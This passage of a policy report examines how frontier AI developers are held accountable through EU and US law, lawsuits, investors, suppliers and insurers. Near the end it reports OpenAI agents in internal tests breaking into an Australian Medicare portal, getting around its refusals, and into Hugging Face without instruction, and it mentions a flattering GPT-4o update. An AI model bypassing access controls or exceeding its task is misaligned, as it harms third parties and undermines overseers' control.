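The slowness of enforcement is a bigger weakness. None of these articles requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. By the time officials have asked questions, read the answers and tested the model, its successor may be on sale. Washington's June order to Anthropic took effect the same evening, whereas the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it can impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are worth having, but they make the power to recall a model poorly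 suited to an emergency.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

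Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, which is a finished product built on a model. For models themselves, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an information request and makes no exception for simple ones, so a developer that relied on the title would be taking a considerable risk.

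The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the first serious test of these powers. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with actual incidents. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

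In October the Commission asked both companies about the attacks and whether they had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies. The companies could point out that the AI Act exempts research and that the attacks happened during internal tests. The Commission could answer that a developer whose tests result in break-ins at other organisations has failed to assess its risks. If that argument succeeds, the Act will apply to some of what developers do before a release.

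The Commission has few people for this work. Agence Europe put the AI Office's staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases under that law within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but the platforms began to take their duties more seriously. The AI Office may have the same effect on developers if they believe it could eventually order a recall.

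### What American states can do

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable. But the company writes the framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and explains why. A developer that released a dangerous model after openly describing the danger would probably have complied.

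The law is more useful for models the public never sees. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Neither provision lets the state halt anything, but the state may learn of a problem while the model is still inside the company.

California and New York both considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315.

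The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue, and the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 3 percent. A state attorney general can multiply the amount by proving several violations, and bad publicity may cost the company more than the fine. Even so, a company under pressure to launch is unlikely to delay for a month to avoid a $1 million penalty.

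Two other California bills dealt with who should check developers' claims. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected complaints about them. Enrolment would help outsiders judge the kind of auditor that the White House Accord asks companies to hire voluntarily. Neither bill would have let an auditor stop a release, and certification under SB 813 would have been voluntary.

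### The fight over preemption

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, and an agency can sometimes do so with a rule that Congress has authorised, but the president can't do it by executive order alone.

Supporters of preemption first tried to get it through Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt failed later that year. In March 2026 the White House and House Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

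Meanwhile, Trump had signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and required the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set up this AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Commerce review and two other steps had stalled by May.

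The task force has a difficult case to make. Unless a federal law expressly overrides state law, it usually does so only where the two conflict, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued that its existing powers could still implicitly preempt laws such as Colorado's. The department can also argue that a state law interferes too much with trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that affected how farmers elsewhere raised pigs, so a court won't strike down a state's rules merely because they affect out-of-state companies.

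Lawsuits may have helped push Colorado to replace its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the original Act in 2025 after businesses objected.

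On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the work of the January one and has a much broader job. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities, and settles overlaps between investigations. It also drafts guidance on prosecutions and compliance, advises on legislation, and links the department to the president's Super Intelligence Force. Two officials who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche run it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

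The new task force could help prosecutors who have never handled an AI case, but it could also slow them down. It may ask them to notify it before they open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. This gives companies' lawyers another office to approach, according to National Law Review. The task force has no stated power to veto a case, but a prosecutor in California might hesitate to charge a developer if officials in Washington, who are also responsible for promoting AI innovation, have expressed doubts.

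### One national rule or many state laws

Companies sell the same frontier model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, even though voters in other states have no say in its laws. A national regulator could also use classified information about threats and hire a specialist team that few states could afford. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation when American competitiveness depends on it. At the same event, Andy Jung of TechFreedom said that federal preemption of state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits.

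States reply that they have acted while Congress has not. Butler (2025), who runs EPIC, argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that states can test policies that Congress may later copy, and that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

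The patchwork argument depends on whether the laws conflict. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, pointed to a conflict in online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But California's and New York's frontier laws closely resemble each other. A developer that has to report an incident within 72 hours in one state and 15 days in the other can send both reports within 72 hours. The case for preemption is therefore stronger for consumer products than for frontier safety.

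A strong national law would probably still work better than fifty state laws for the most capable models. But if Congress overrode state rules before writing its own, no American statute would require frontier developers to publish their safety plans or report serious incidents.

### What Congress is considering

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation lasting 30 days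 could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. Both the new duties and the broadest limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the expiry of the audit requirement is a concern for the same reason.

The two representatives' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from creating new substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave most other state laws alone, but those three subjects are the ones a frontier safety law is likely to cover.

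The midterm elections on 3 November changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it preempts only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

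Such "floor preemption" would protect stronger state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. One state might require faster incident reports but impose lower fines. Courts could take years to compare laws like these, and developers would not get the single rule they want. Butler instead proposes that Congress match the best state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts in the usual way.

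A deadlock is quite likely even with the new majorities. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, expected Democrats to reject broad preemption and Trump to refuse any bill that leaves state laws standing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House to reach 290 votes and 11 in the Senate to reach 67. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the same agency, said a compromise limited to safety testing might have better prospects.

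Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. Democrats and allied groups have signalled that they will examine developers' disclosure of safety incidents and the administration's handling of chip exports. A subpoena, like the FTC's inquiry, can't stop a release. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help assess the causes of AI incidents.

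States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Texas, Ohio and three other states. Attorneys general can apply ordinary consumer-protection law to developers without waiting for a frontier AI statute.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't regulate a frontier model where a company trains it, but they can set conditions for selling or using it on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the EU and 19 countries and territories, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, have done so. By outside estimates, none hosted a developer that had trained a model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues also selected for regional spread and for languages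 they could read.

Five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals in full and recorded provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded that too.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of the four subjects. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision on each. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Bans applied to how people use a system nearly four times as often as to what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for misuse before they can act. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required developers to have their models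 evaluated.

These figures come from a draft, and the sample was not random. The study also leaves out defence and court decisions, so it may understate what some governments can do. The number of provisions is less informative than their content, since one clear power to suspend a product could matter more than a dozen reporting duties. But these limits do not easily explain the absence of binding evaluation duties, because the researchers looked specifically for them.

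The researchers argue that countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. A government could give its evaluation body the power to suspend a model's sale, require incident reports from developers as well as their customers, or make testing a condition of public contracts. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting duties on providers that are among the most demanding in the sample. Anton Leicht, a critic the study discusses at length, thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI, because they have little hope of constraining American developers.

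A safety rule in one market may give everyone a safer model if it requires changes to the model itself, because making a separate version for each market may be too expensive. If a rule requires only paperwork, a developer can give European officials a long risk assessment and other governments a short one for the same model, at little extra cost. A small country has less influence than the EU in either case, because a developer loses less money by leaving its market. If the developer leaves, the country's residents lose the product but may still be attacked by criminals elsewhere who use it.

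### Suing a developer

Someone harmed by an AI system can also sue. To win a negligence claim in an American court, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. For a product liability claim, she must instead show that the product was defective, often by identifying a safer design the company could have used. Causation is hard to prove under either theory because a user's own decision often comes between the model's answer and the injury. Negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's orders in an AI-assisted cyberattack might have no negligence claim even if the developer was careless.

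Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies tested several of these questions. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, remained a defendant. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

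The settlement left the main legal questions open. The judge had ruled only that the case could continue, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which other judges are free to reject. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win. The resulting precedents may therefore make developers look safer from liability than they are.

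Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters could show no damage. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that he had broken its terms of use, an argument that attributes the harm to the user.

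In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Unlike most injured people, the authors did not have to prove a loss, because copyright law sets minimum damages for each work. The judge had found that training on the books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The case settled before an appeals court could review either finding.

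Congress could settle some of the questions these cases left open. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. Claimants would no longer have to establish this in each state, but they would still need to prove that the system had a defect and that the defect caused their injury.

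## How much do customers, investors and suppliers decide?

Customers, investors, suppliers and insurers have changed some AI developers' decisions, but it is hard to find a case in which any of them made a developer more careful. The best reason to think that markets have more control over AI than governments or courts do is that a developer can lose customers in a week, whereas a lawsuit can take years, and that no developer can train its next model without money or chips.

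### How customers switch

Most business customers use a frontier model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the developer's computers and get an answer back. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. In the simplest case, a customer can change supplier by replacing the model's name and the access key in its code. Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock make this easier by offering several developers' models in one place. A customer can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. That lag hardly matters to a company that uses a model to sort invoices, but it might matter a lot to one that has to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

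Anthropic depends heavily on its customers, and most of them can leave easily because they pay only for what they use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over a year. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but none accounted for more than 10 percent. So no single customer can dictate terms to Anthropic, but it could lose revenue quickly if many customers left over the same complaint.

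This may have happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by a little under half, which was still fast by most companies' standards but much slower than before. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the models, saying that customers disliked three versions of Opus in a row, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Apart from data retention, the complaints were about how useful the models were, not how safe.

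Customers can change a developer's decisions, but they push for what they like, which isn't always good for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, to which many people had become attached. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was also the model in the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed later in August.

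Developers can also force customers off models they would rather keep. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several other models would stop working in its API on 11 December 2026. Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) would stop the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). At listed prices, a company that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets 100 million back pays $450. The replacement OpenAI recommends would cost $1,500, while a smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $150. The company may therefore save money by switching to GPT-6 Luna, but it would first have to check that the model does the job.

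Google planned to handle two of its older models differently, automatically sending requests for them to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but the answers may change. A company that spent months testing the old model might not notice the switch. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model itself, since nobody else can retire that copy.

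### Who should approve an action?

Being able to leave a developer does not necessarily give a customer control while it stays. Wang wants deployers to have the final say over consequential actions, and compares them with developers on six criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
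| Context sensitivity | Can they tell apart actions that look alike but differ under local rules? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Do the controls survive a change of supplier or software? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does a record remain of the action, the review and the policy behind it? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see dangerous capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
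| Anti-concentration | Does the arrangement avoid giving a few companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

Wang's comparison favours deployers by five to one, but Wang chose the criteria and gave the scores. Two of the criteria, portability and evidence, describe what Wang's own scheme, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, is designed to provide. The scheme gives each important action a certificate that records who approved it and what happened, and the deployer keeps the certificates if it changes supplier. Wang admits that being close to the scheme may have biased the comparison. The criteria also shouldn't have equal weight, because one of them concerns catastrophes.

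This argument is harder to defend when a bank can't inspect the model it uses. Wang replies that hidden flaws are a reason for developers to disclose more, not to take over the bank's decisions. That seems right, and few people would want OpenAI to decide who gets a mortgage.

But the bank can only use its authority well if it knows when something is wrong. Suppose a model misreads one loan application in 20,000. If the bank tests it on 10,000 old applications before using it, there is a 61 percent chance that the test will miss the fault. With two million applications a year, the model will then misread about 100. The bank can overrule the model on any of these, but it has no particular reason to look at them. A hospital with fewer patients would take even longer to notice a fault this rare.

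The developer may know about the fault from its own tests or from other customers. Wang cites two figures that suggest deployers can't count on hearing about it. The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and in an IBM survey two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Deployers should probably have the final say over their own actions, but unless developers have a duty to report known faults and changes, deployers will often have formal authority and little effective control. A large bank may be able to put such a duty in its contract, but a rural hospital probably can't.

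### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

Developers can drop customers too. Cursor is a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel its contract after the change of control. Two weeks after the purchase, it announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would give Cursor no new models and would stop supplying it on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed.

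OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over. Musk had also admitted in court that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, a practice called distillation (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). These are reasonable grounds for distrust, though OpenAI was also deciding whether to supply a direct competitor run by Musk, who had sued it.

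Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through a cloud service, though according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), this wouldn't restore some convenient features that relied on Cursor's own connection. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Losing OpenAI would have been a nuisance for Cursor, but the same notice could have put a company out of business if its whole product was built on OpenAI's models.

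OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access in November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that made the GPT-6 models, including Astra, available in Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

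OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may want more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The companies haven't published the new protections, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used its threat to win strong ones from a customer it distrusted, or gave up a serious objection for the sake of business and accepted weak ones.

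### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors won't let developers slow down. They reason that the money already spent on building can't be recovered, and the remaining investment depends on the same bet on speed. This is the strongest version of the claim that markets control AI, and Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, is the best company to test it on.

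Anthropic has to book computing capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use. Its amended prospectus of 2 November puts its purchase commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This is the most complete figure, and it is more reliable than outside estimates because it comes from the company's own legal filing.

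The lower figures in circulation mostly count less:

- Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information of up to $517 billion for deals made in the eleven months to August.
- Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the contracts with seven named suppliers in the original prospectus and gets about $637 billion.
- A New York Times tally reached $807 billion, but this included deals whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

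How much Anthropic could avoid paying matters more than the exact total. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that many parts of its agreements cannot be cancelled or require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity.

Anthropic can easily afford this in the short run. It owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion per quarter. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale was expected to bring in about $79.4 billion more. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments three times over, even if no customer paid anything. The full $895.4 billion, however, equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To pay for the later years, Anthropic is relying on its revenue to keep growing fast, which probably requires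 better models.

Less is known about OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares. In November 2025 Altman said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of that year. Both figures are out of date after a year of very fast growth. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic made a small operating profit. If OpenAI's commitments are still anywhere near that size, it can less easily afford an expensive delay than Anthropic can.

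### How a fixed commitment makes delay more expensive

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer expects $60 billion in revenue this year if it launches its next model on time. It will spend $40 billion on compute and $15 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $5 billion. Its safety team asks for a three-month delay, which would cost $2 billion a month in lost sales, or $6 billion in total.

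If the developer can hand back the chips it would have used and save $1.5 billion a month, the safety delay costs only $1.5 billion overall and still leaves a profit of $3.5 billion. If it must pay for the chips anyway, the delay costs $6 billion, four times as much, and the developer loses $1 billion.

Delaying no longer saves any of the compute bill. The developer pays it whether or not it delays, so the size of the bill doesn't affect the decision. The developer might find another use for the chips, such as serving existing customers. If that earned $1 billion a month, the delay would cost $3 billion. The developer could also use the chips for safety research, which wouldn't bring in money but might shorten the delay.

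Investors have so far been more relaxed about delay than this example might suggest. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus, but investors still paid $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78, and the company sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. The share price rose by more than a third on the first day of trading.

They may, however, have seen the delay as a brief exception. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development unilaterally, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record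 IPO*. A year's delay, while bills came due and customers moved to a rival's model, would test that promise much better than a six-week one.

### What shareholders can vote on

If investors did lose patience, they couldn't vote Amodei out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
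| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the co-founders have 50.1 percent of that vote, so public shareholders could not elect a director against the co-founders' wishes even if they all agreed. Public shareholders also get no vote on when to train or release a model, which the company's managers and directors decide.

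thezvi points out that the co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust's majority on the board therefore protects the public less than it first appears to, because the people it is supposed to check can defeat it with the help of their own staff. The arrangement lets the founders resist shareholders who want more speed, but it would also let them ignore shareholders who wanted more caution.

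Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This makes a costly delay easier to defend if a shareholder sues, but it doesn't oblige the directors to delay.

Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' holdings. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day of trading, while most other existing holders had to wait up to 180 days. The employees Anthropic relies on to report safety breaches will therefore see each day how much bad news lowers the value of their own shares.

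Listing also gives outsiders more information, because a public company has to publish its results every quarter. This can expose a problem the company would prefer to keep quiet, but it also draws attention to each disappointing quarter. OpenAI may soon face the same pressures. *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's listing is now expected next year.

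Investors can have great influence even without a vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. No investor had a seat on the board or the right to reverse the decision. But Microsoft, the largest investor and the main supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

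This is the clearest case of investors helping to change a developer's most important decision. The employees' threat mattered most, and many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because it gave them somewhere to go with enough chips to continue their work. An investor that could offer only money would probably have had much less effect.

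### The companies that provide the chips

Suppliers of compute could stop a developer more directly than shareholders can. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and Google and Amazon design their own. All three depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make their most advanced chips. Most developers rent much of their capacity from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller cloud company.

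Anthropic has spread its business among several cloud suppliers. Daily Sabah reports that the company has committed about $114.5 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Google's share is about 18 percent of Anthropic's $637 billion in contracts with named suppliers. Losing Google would hurt Anthropic because replacing that much capacity could take years, but the company would probably survive. Using several suppliers protects it much less against a problem at TSMC.

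Anthropic's suppliers also own part of the company. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. At the offer price in Anthropic's stock market listing, each had a stake worth more than $100 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. Much of the money that suppliers invest comes back to them when Anthropic buys chips and computing time.

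A supplier in this position has little reason to make a developer slow down, because it would lose sales and reduce the value of its own shares. Google and SpaceX might gain from weakening Anthropic because they also build rival models, but SpaceX would give up about $15 billion a year. This may be why Anthropic is willing to buy from competitors. Anthropic is still exposed if one of them decides that winning the AI race is worth more than Anthropic's payments.

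The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2024 that the AI market was fiercely competitive but could become much more concentrated. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest companies can spread the cost over more sales. Korinek and Vipra also warned that a company active at several stages, from chips to finished products, could use its strength at one stage to gain an advantage at another. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The deals also gave the cloud companies some rights to be consulted and access to sensitive information.

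These findings show that suppliers can shape a developer's business, but not that they have made its AI safer. No major supplier has publicly refused to provide compute because it thought a particular model was too dangerous to train. The concentration of suppliers matters more for governments, which can reach many developers by regulating a few companies, as they already do with export controls on chips. If dozens of companies could make these chips, the controls would be much harder to enforce.

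### Insurers

Insurers, unlike the other three groups, lose money directly when something goes wrong. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

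A company whose policy contains one of these exclusions has to bear the loss itself, buy special cover or use AI more carefully. In principle, insurers could also require a developer to pass safety tests before covering it, much as they ask a factory to install sprinklers. But a developer with more than $100 billion in cash can pay for ordinary accidents itself, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes. Hospitals and small banks need insurance much more, so these exclusions will probably affect who uses AI well before they affect how developers build it.

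## Who answers for harm across borders without an international framework?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website, and in July a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and neither incident physically hurt anyone. Deciding who answers to whom proved difficult even in these cases, where the facts are mostly agreed and the company has admitted mistakes.

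### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and moved on to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. The portal rejected some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the restriction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent read some internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

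| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
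| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

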